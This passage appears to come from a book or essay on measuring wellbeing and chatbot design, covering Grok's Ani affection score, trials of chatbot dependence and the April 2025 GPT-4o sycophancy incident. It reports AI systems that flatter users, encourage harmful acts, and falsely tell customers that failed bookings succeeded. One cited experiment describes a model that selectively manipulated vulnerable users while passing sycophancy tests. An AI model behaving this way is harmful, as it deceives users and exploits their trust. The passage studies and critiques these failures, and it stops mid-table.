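These results weaken Nozick's evidence without showing that he was wrong. A real friend may be worth more than an imaginary one even if people refuse the machine partly out of habit. If Nozick is right, even an accurate score for feelings is incomplete. The company could add facts about Ruth's life, such as whether Daniel came round when he said he would, and the argument gives no reason to reject a score that includes them. A convinced hedonist will not accept that a score for feelings leaves anything out.

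### A child, a carer and a nation

In A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being (2017), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that wellbeing means different things for a sick child, a carer and a nation, so no single measure can serve them all. A hospital might reasonably ask whether a child is in pain, can play and has a parent nearby. Those questions would reveal little about the child's exhausted father, who may most need sleep and a weekend off. Neither list would be much use to a government assessing how the country is doing.

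A measure that suits one setting well is often hard to use anywhere else. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. If a king gave each of his soldiers a hide, each could feed a family, whereas if he gave them ten acres each, some would get fertile river valley and others would get land that grew almost nothing. But only local people could say how much land made a hide, so officials who governed from a distance needed acres.

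The best reply to Alexandrova is that we sometimes need a common unit. A council that can pay for either a hospital playroom or weekend breaks for carers has to compare them, and it can't do that with separate measures. The life satisfaction question partly solves this by letting each person decide what matters in their own life. However, a two-year-old can't answer it. Alexandrova's argument is therefore a good reason not to use one measure for everyone, but it supports careful measurement within each setting.

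### When the number takes over

Nguyen himself is concerned with how numbers affect the people who use them. A relative of his went on a long European holiday with two old friends who both wore step counters. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

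He calls this value capture. It happens when people's surroundings offer a simplified version of their rich or still-developing values, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it to themselves. They may not notice. For example, an academic can sincerely say she cares about truth while judging each of her papers by its citation count.

Value capture differs from Goodhart's law because it can happen without the measure failing. The step counters on the holiday may have kept counting steps perfectly, but their owners came to care less about everything else.

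Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied a magazine's rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, students often chose by reading about a school's mission, visiting it and thinking about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most students seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Some were being practical, because employers look at the rankings too, so it is hard to tell how many had changed their values.

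The United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life is better evidence, because a higher place brought no concrete reward. The UN published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments largely ignored the report and competed to move up.

Clear numbers are attractive because they make it easy to see how we are doing and to explain ourselves to others. But institutions need measures that work for people who have little in common, so their measures leave out whatever is particular to one person. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, for example, trying to climb harder and harder grades made him miserable, and he began to enjoy the sport when he looked for elegant climbs instead. In his book *The Score* (2026), he describes chasing scores in his career too. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he pursued journal rankings until he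 was so bored with his work that he nearly left philosophy.

Nguyen accepts that people buy step counters because they want a push, and that the push works. He says value capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks. He objects mainly to people letting a score decide for them, and sees nothing wrong with using a number while staying in charge of it. Someone might count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier and happier, and give up counting if they don't. Shared targets also make sense for vaccination or carbon emissions, where millions of people have to act together, but he sees much less to gain from everyone adopting the same target for fitness or family life.

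Nguyen remarks that no "Friendbit" existed to compete with the step counters on that holiday. Suppose the company builds one that scores Ruth's friendship with Daniel by how often they message each other. She might send him a joke every morning to keep the score up, and feel pleased with a 9 in a month when she never asked how he was. The app would have counted the messages correctly. She could protect herself by asking now and then whether the score still reflected her friendship with Daniel. A chatbot in training won't do this for itself, so the people training it have to, and they need to be willing to abandon a score that is still going up.

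## Companion chatbots and the affection score

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to the app for its chatbot, Grok, at first for paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025). The feature is close to the imagined Friendbit, except that one of the two friends is software. The best known companion is Ani, a young woman in a black gothic dress who speaks aloud and plays the user's girlfriend. A meter tracks how the relationship is going, and as it rises her voice changes and users can unlock new outfits.

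### How Ani keeps score

Most of what outsiders know about the meter comes from leaked settings. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website revealed the instructions behind several characters, including Ani. *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, a copy of the settings that the user cyoungberg posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes the scoring rules.

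This copy is unofficial and undated, but part of it can be checked against *xAI Ani System Prompt*, a separate copy of Ani's instructions in English and Chinese, which has almost the same description of her character. The English version also includes the instruction to use "a happy, curious voice", which cyoungberg's copy assigns to scores from 6 to 35. The Chinese version has the voice instruction for the next band up. This is the pattern we would expect if the score sets the voice.

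After each exchange, a language model reads the conversation and decides how many points to add or take away. It follows one of three sets of rules, depending on the stage of the relationship:

| What the user does | Neutral | Interested | Intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says hello | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes ordinary conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is kind, creative and curious about Ani | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
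| Opens up about hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Pays a sexual compliment | no rule | no rule | +5 to +10 |
| Is rude or obnoxious | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |
| Is off-putting or too forward for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | −3 to −8 |

*Complete Guide to Ani*, by the software company CyberLink, gives the score's range as −10 to +15. In cyoungberg's copy, the extremes are −14 and +12, and they limit how much a single message can change the score, not the score itself. The −10 matches the first stage, but nothing in the copy matches the +15, so CyberLink may have been describing another version or been wrong.

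The running total goes from 0 to 100 and has five bands. Ani sounds sad from 0 to 5 and happy and curious from 6 to 35. Her voice then gets softer as the total rises, and above 75 she is open to sexual topics. Suppose Ruth tries the app and starts from 0. She says hello (+1), asks about Ani's dog (+2) and mentions the promotion she missed (+2). Her total is now 5, so Ani still sounds sad. Ruth then says how lovely Ani is to talk to (+8), which raises the total to 13, and Ani becomes happy and curious.

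The link between points and levels is less clear. In cyoungberg's copy, an outfit change needs 200 points, labelled level 3 in the settings. The bands stop at 100, so each level may take 100 points before the count restarts, but no rule in the copy confirms this. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a fan page, says that a lingerie outfit unlocks at level 5, and Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* records users' claims to have found a "LVL 5" mode on 14 July 2025, around the time of the launch. xAI may have changed the threshold.

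The latest first-hand check is *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), a review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for children. Its testers used Grok from November 2025 to January 2026. Their relationship level rose as they talked to a companion and did things it "liked", and streaks of unbroken use unlocked clothing. It is unclear whether xAI has kept these features since then.

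### What the score measures

Ani's affection score avoids the problem of unequal steps between points that affects life satisfaction scores, because xAI decided what each point is worth.

Ani's affection score is calculated by grading the user's messages with rules the company wrote, so it wouldn't measure her fondness for the user even if a language model could have feelings. Her instructions describe her as "CRAZY IN LOVE" and extremely jealous whether the score is 0 or 100. A higher score changes her voice, the grading rules and her wardrobe.

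The score might be a rough sign of the user's fondness for Ani, since people who like a character probably compliment it more. But the app rewards compliments with outfits, so users who want an outfit have a reason to flatter her. This reverses preference training, because the user, rather than the model, learns which remarks are rewarded.

The rules also imply a view of closeness. In the intimate stage, the model has to consider whether the user is being vulnerable and sharing true feelings, but talking about a hardship earns at most 2 points, while a sexual compliment earns up to 10. Ani's rules would score most of what Daniel did for Ruth, listening for half an hour and visiting on Saturday, as ordinary conversation, worth 0 points.

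There is a good case for affection scores in companion chatbots. Dating simulations, a type of video game that became popular in Japan in the 1990s, have long kept an affection score for each character. Choosing the right gift raises the score and opens a new scene, and hardly anyone mistakes the score for love. The Grok app also shows users its levels. Tech Dev Notes' *grok companion valentine* describes a companion whose level appears on the right of the screen. The rules for Ani, another Grok companion, penalise rudeness, which is better than having her stay adoring however people treat her. A shy person might also get some harmless practice from talking to her.

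The defence works for adults who treat Ani as a game, but a dating simulation usually has a fixed script and an ending, whereas Ani can produce new replies indefinitely. According to Common Sense Media, Grok's companions send notifications inviting users back, act possessively and compare themselves with the user's real friends. Teenagers could reach the adult characters by lying about their age. Common Sense Media concludes that these features create dependency, but its testers recorded what the app does and did not measure its effects on users.

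### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Two trials, each a month long, measured this with other chatbots, though neither included a meter or outfits to unlock. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies had found that using a chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term, and they wanted to know what happens over a longer period. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

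Researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice. They also assigned some people personal topics and others impersonal ones, and let the rest choose their own. Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), time spent with other people (0 to 5), compulsive use of the chatbot, and emotional dependence on it (1 to 5), which covers feeling a need for it and distress at being without it.

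On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is strong evidence of what chatbots do, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

The random assignment supports firmer conclusions. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.35 minutes of people who typed. After adjusting for time spent, the engaging-voice group ended up 0.03 points less lonely and 0.11 points less dependent than the text group. These differences are tiny, and they disappeared among people who talked for longer each day. An AI classifier flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring users' boundaries, compared with 3% for text, though Fang and colleagues suggest that this may be because voice chats sometimes cut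 people off.

Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and more compulsive in their use, and they saw less of other people. Across the three designs, however, more minutes went with slightly better scores. The company could therefore cite minutes of use as evidence of either benefit or harm.

The researchers did not assign how long people talked, so heavy use may not have caused the loneliness. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Most participants were also barely attached to the chatbot. On average, they talked for 5.32 minutes a day, just over the required five, and scored 1.45 for dependence after the first week, close to the bottom of the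 scale.

Personal conversations had mixed effects. Compared with people who chose their own topics, those who discussed personal matters ended slightly lonelier (by 0.03 points) but slightly less dependent (by 0.06).

### Liking and wanting

People can want something more while enjoying it less, as when someone keeps opening a phone game that stopped being fun weeks ago. Psychologists who study addiction call the pleasure "liking" and the pull to come back "wanting", and the two usually rise and fall together. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendly chatbot separates them.

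The researchers needed to make one chatbot friendlier or colder by precise amounts. They couldn't just tell it to be friendly, because participants could talk it out of the role. Instead, they changed the lists of numbers, h, that a language model turns text into. They trained another list, v, that pushes h towards replies with jokes, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user, and then replaced h with h + λv. Setting λ to 1 gives the friendliest version, 0 leaves the model unchanged, and −1 gives a formal, detached one. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and checked with 297 people that the friendliness rose steadily with λ and that the replies still made sense.

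They then assigned 2,028 British adults at random to one of the versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half, chosen at random, discussed emotional and personal topics, and the others discussed British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

After each conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. At first, they rated the friendly versions about 11 points more engaging than the detached ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to about 4 points, as ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the detached ones rose by 0.19. Over the whole month, people found the friendly versions no more helpful than the detached ones.

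Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Kirk and colleagues measured it mainly by asking people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the friendly versions. It grew by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendly ones. After a month, users of the friendly versions were also 5.83 points more interested in having AI companions in the future, adjusting for their initial interest, whereas a single conversation had no such effect.

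Sadness at parting isn't necessarily a bad sign. Ruth may be sad when Daniel goes home, and people in good relationships often feel less excitement and more attachment over the years. Kirk and colleagues accept this but argue that a deepening friendship should also bring a growing sense of being understood. With these chatbots, that sense declined by 1.70 points a week, and faster with the friendly versions. But it stayed about 10 points higher with the friendly versions over the month, so their users had not stopped feeling understood. The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

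To reduce their reliance on self-reports, the researchers let people choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation, which would put the figure for one conversation at around 28%. On average, the friendly versions got no more goodbyes than the detached ones, because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. About 16% of the coldest version's users who said goodbye felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

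Liking and wanting moved together for most people, with both rising for 45% and both falling for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this last group as showing signs of dependency. But wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two changes were independent, we would expect about 28% of people to show both. The 23% is therefore not by itself evidence that chatbots make liking and wanting diverge.

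The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows the pattern for every 23 who use a friendly chatbot instead of a detached one. That is about 25% of users against 21%, so most people who showed the pattern with the friendly version would probably have shown it with the detached one too. For people who also talked about their emotions, as companion users usually do, the estimate is one extra person in 11. The risk is real but modest, and the estimates come from a month of short conversations with people who mostly weren't looking for a companion.

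The friendly versions did not improve people's health either. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The friendly and detached versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health. The emotional health estimate was precise enough to rule out a benefit of more than about 0.05. Mood improved slightly more after a friendly conversation, by 2.53 points, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

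People who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotion group was no different and the politics group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time people could have spent on something more useful. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation, so the politics group's gain might have another cause.

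The trial also weakens the argument that users know it's only a game. After a month, people with the friendly versions placed their chatbot about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, though most still didn't believe it.

### Which number would have looked like success

Suppose the company that makes Ruth's chatbot ran Kirk's trial and had to choose one version to sell. If it went by ratings after the first conversation, which are close to what preference training uses, it would choose the moderately friendly version (λ = 0.5) over the friendliest, which put people off. It would choose the same version if it went by how many users wanted an AI companion in the future, and it might well interpret that wish as loyalty. Users' sadness at parting would also favour this version.

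A system that optimised helpfulness or health questionnaire scores would have no reason to prefer a friendly version of the chatbot over a detached one. But users can give a rating in a second, while a health questionnaire takes a month to show any effect.

Companies may already be heading towards the version people found hardest to leave. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model grade the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that friendliness had risen by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as friendly as their version would be at λ = 0.28.

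The gap in how engaging people found the two kinds of chatbot narrowed by about 0.36 points a session, so the result depends on when the ratings are collected. If the gap had kept narrowing at that rate, which nobody has tested, it would have disappeared after about 30 sessions, or six weeks with one session each weekday.

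## GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

In April 2025 OpenAI discovered the risk of relying on quick ratings. On Friday 25 April it finished rolling out a new version of ChatGPT's default language model, GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Over the weekend people began posting the chatbot's absurdly flattering replies. When one user described saving a toaster from a runaway trolley instead of three cows and two cats, ChatGPT replied that the choice wasn't wrong, only revealing, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*.

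Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, as well as flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

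### How the signals combine

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts, and changing those weights changes the model.

The April update added a signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its information was. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

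Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT about her missed promotion. A frank reply asks what the panel said was missing, and a flattering one says the panel was blind to her talent. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward, and the model predicts a 0.55 chance of a thumbs-up. The flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main reward, with a 0.85 chance of a thumbs-up. If thumbs-up has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

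- frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.55w = 0.8 − 0.25w
- flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.85w = 0.6 + 0.25w

The two replies score the same at w = 0.4. The frank reply scores higher below that value and the flattering one above it. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model can become sycophantic without any change in what users like or in what the main reward favours.

Changes that are harmless separately can also do damage together. At w = 0.3, the frank reply wins by 0.725 to 0.675. Suppose another team adds a friendliness signal that also has weight 0.3 and happens to give the two replies the same scores as thumbs-up does. This signal is also harmless when tested alone. With both signals in place, the main reward's weight falls to 0.4, and the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

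This can happen without anyone deceiving Ruth. She may know that the panel had its reasons and still enjoy being told otherwise, so her thumbs-up is an honest sign that she liked the reply. OpenAI notes that the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A small lead in the total score can produce a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of preference training that multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose the model originally flatters Ruth 20% of the time. At w = 0.5, the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher than the alternative, and training raises its share to 40% if β is 20 and to 83% if β is 60. At w = 0.3, it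 scores 0.05 lower, and its share falls to 8% if β is 20 and to 1% if β is 60.

In its first, simpler explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The two explanations are consistent, since a thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply. There may have been other causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's accounts do not give the weights of the training signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up.

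### Why the checks passed

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy.

The New York Times journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, and one, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

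OpenAI's A/B test results were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The tests measure thumbs-up ratings, users' choices between replies, and patterns of use. Since the company had just trained the model to get more thumbs-ups, good results mostly showed that the training had worked.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and created a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results, but the warning sounds more specific in the Times account.

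OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. There was a reasonable case for trusting them, since a few employees' impressions can be wrong and a company that overrules its customers on matters of taste may be imposing its own. But only the employees who tested the update could judge whether the model's praise was deserved, and OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

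It is unclear why people in the A/B test liked HH when so many others complained about it. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority, or people may enjoy flattery in a single reply but find it grating once they notice that everyone gets it. The second explanation would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback, but the company has not published data that would distinguish between them.

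The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those updates included the March version that the company had just restored. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose the improvements in maths, science and coding.

### What researchers had already found

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that human feedback can reward flattery. They tested five assistants from three companies. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

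To find out why, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from human preference data that Anthropic had used in training. They labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although any single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies, all else equal.

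The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies that either corrected them or agreed with them persuasively. They scored the replies with the reward model that Anthropic had trained on human and AI judgements and used to train Claude 2. The reply that agreed scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the reply that agreed, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

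The 95% figure needs some care because the bare corrections gave no reasons, and the researchers had picked each flattering reply from 4,096 attempts to make it as convincing as possible. The human raters had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so some of them were probably just fooled. The worry with Ruth's thumbs-up is that she likes the flattery whether or not it fools her.

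Training on these preferences did not always increase sycophancy. During Claude 2's training some kinds increased, such as praising an argument because the user liked it, but others didn't. Shapira and colleagues explain that training makes agreement with a false belief more common when agreeing replies earn more reward than correcting ones, and less common when they earn less. They had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of several replies made the result more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest.

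Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with something false. In Ruth's example at w = 0.5, a penalty of 0.05 on the flattering reply would cancel its lead and keep flattery at its original 20%. This requires a program that reliably recognises undeserved agreement, and they warn that a model in training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

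They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they tap thumbs-up, because people reward answers that share their misconceptions.

More recent work suggests that people's taste for flattery varies a lot with who is rating and how. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, so they also graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In three large sets of human preferences, raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the claim deserved agreement.

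For moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public rate replies to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values from paid raters in five countries. This difference fits Shapira's conjecture, but the two datasets differ in other ways, and neither contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up data. The difference weakens the general claim that people prefer flattery, and it suggests that developers could reduce sycophancy by changing whom they ask for ratings and how.

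Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models with and without a user profile just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had said that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### When only a few users reward flattery

Six months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model directly on thumbs-up ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

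Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage simulated users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, when those users rewarded encouragement. Another version learned to tell customers it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed, because they couldn't see the error and gave higher ratings to good news.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them in harmful ways, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard sycophancy tests. Using another AI system to remove harmful conversations from the training data sometimes helped, but the booking assistant then learned to talk people out of their trips instead of lying about the booking.

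The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that their ratings do not represent real feedback in every setting. The experiment shows what training can produce when some people reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many such people use ChatGPT. It does suggest OpenAI was lucky that the April update's flattery was crude and widespread enough to draw complaints within two days. If the update had flattered only the few who most enjoyed it, far fewer people would have complained, and the averages in an A/B test would probably have looked normal.

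### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. Within hours, many users were protesting the change under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told Altman the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

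Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the head of ChatGPT confirmed the system might move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. It also reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person called it a partner in their creative business. Others objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post publicly about losing a chatbot are probably not typical users.

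Their attachment could be good evidence that GPT-4o helped them. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who said that the model's warmth had changed their daily life. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, so many of them were not reacting to a first impression, as the April testers may have been. They had also tried the replacement and could compare the two. If people's considered preferences are a guide to what is good for them, these deserve more weight than a thumbs-up.

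The attachment could also have come from the same flaw as the April flattery. OpenAI had been judging versions of GPT-4o partly by whether users liked them and came back, so we would expect people to become attached to it whether or not it was good for them. In April, OpenAI restored a version that Altman himself had called too sycophantic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though that alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused them.

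The protest doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. People also tend to prefer whatever they already have, as De Brigard found when he asked students about leaving a simulated life. Each explanation may be right about some people. A novelist who liked GPT-4o's style had a sensible reason to want it back, but someone it had talked out of seeing their friends might have wanted it back too.

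OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing GPT-4o from a random half of volunteers and comparing both halves' sleep, friendships and mood a few months later, not just whether they wanted it back. Even if GPT-4o had proved bad for its users, those who objected to losing a familiar tool without warning would still have had a fair complaint.

### What OpenAI changed

After the April incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to the judgement of staff who try out the model, and sometimes let volunteers use a version before release. These measures address the failure fairly well, because they let OpenAI stop an update based on evidence other than user approval.

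The company said it was revising how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not say it would stop training on users' ratings. It also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality. Rewarding long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people tire of. But many of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o had been satisfied with it for over a year, so the revised training would probably have rewarded the model for their attachment.

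Commercial pressure continued. By mid-October 2025, Altman was saying that ChatGPT could be a friend again because OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and customers could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In April, HH had beaten the other candidates on measures that included whether users came back daily.

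## Studies that measured approval and benefit separately

OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update could show that users liked the new GPT-4o, but not whether it benefited them. Three groups of researchers have since recorded what people thought of general-purpose chatbots and looked for evidence of how those people fared, though the groups chose very different evidence.

### Asking a chatbot who was right

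Suppose Ruth promised to help Daniel move house but cancelled that morning to have lunch with her manager. Daniel is hurt, and Ruth asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots side with someone in her position, then tested how this affects people.

Researchers use "social sycophancy" to mean excessive affirmation of the user rather than of a factual claim. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with the user. If Ruth writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it has both contradicted and flattered her. Nobody can look up whether she was wrong, as they could if she had misnamed the capital of France.

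Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Of these prompts, 3,027 were ordinary requests for personal advice and 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on whether the writer behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where voters had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The other 6,560 prompts described harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document. Another language model then decided whether each reply endorsed what the user had done.

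The researchers report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be the average of three differences in percentage points: 48 for ordinary advice, 51 for the Reddit posts and 47 for the harmful acts. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because people endorsed none of them. If the 49% is in percentage points, models endorsed the user in about 87% of the ordinary advice cases and people did so in 39%, which is a larger difference than a 49% relative increase.

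However, these rates exclude replies that didn't take a clear side. The typical model took a clear side on about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so a rate of 47% means it endorsed roughly one act in ten, rejected slightly more, and was neutral or unclear on the rest. That is less alarming, but the researchers also found that people often interpret a neutral reply as approval.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. All three were preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their analysis in advance. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum in which voters had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other varied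 whether people believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The agreeable chatbot endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after an agreeable reply than after a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

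| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
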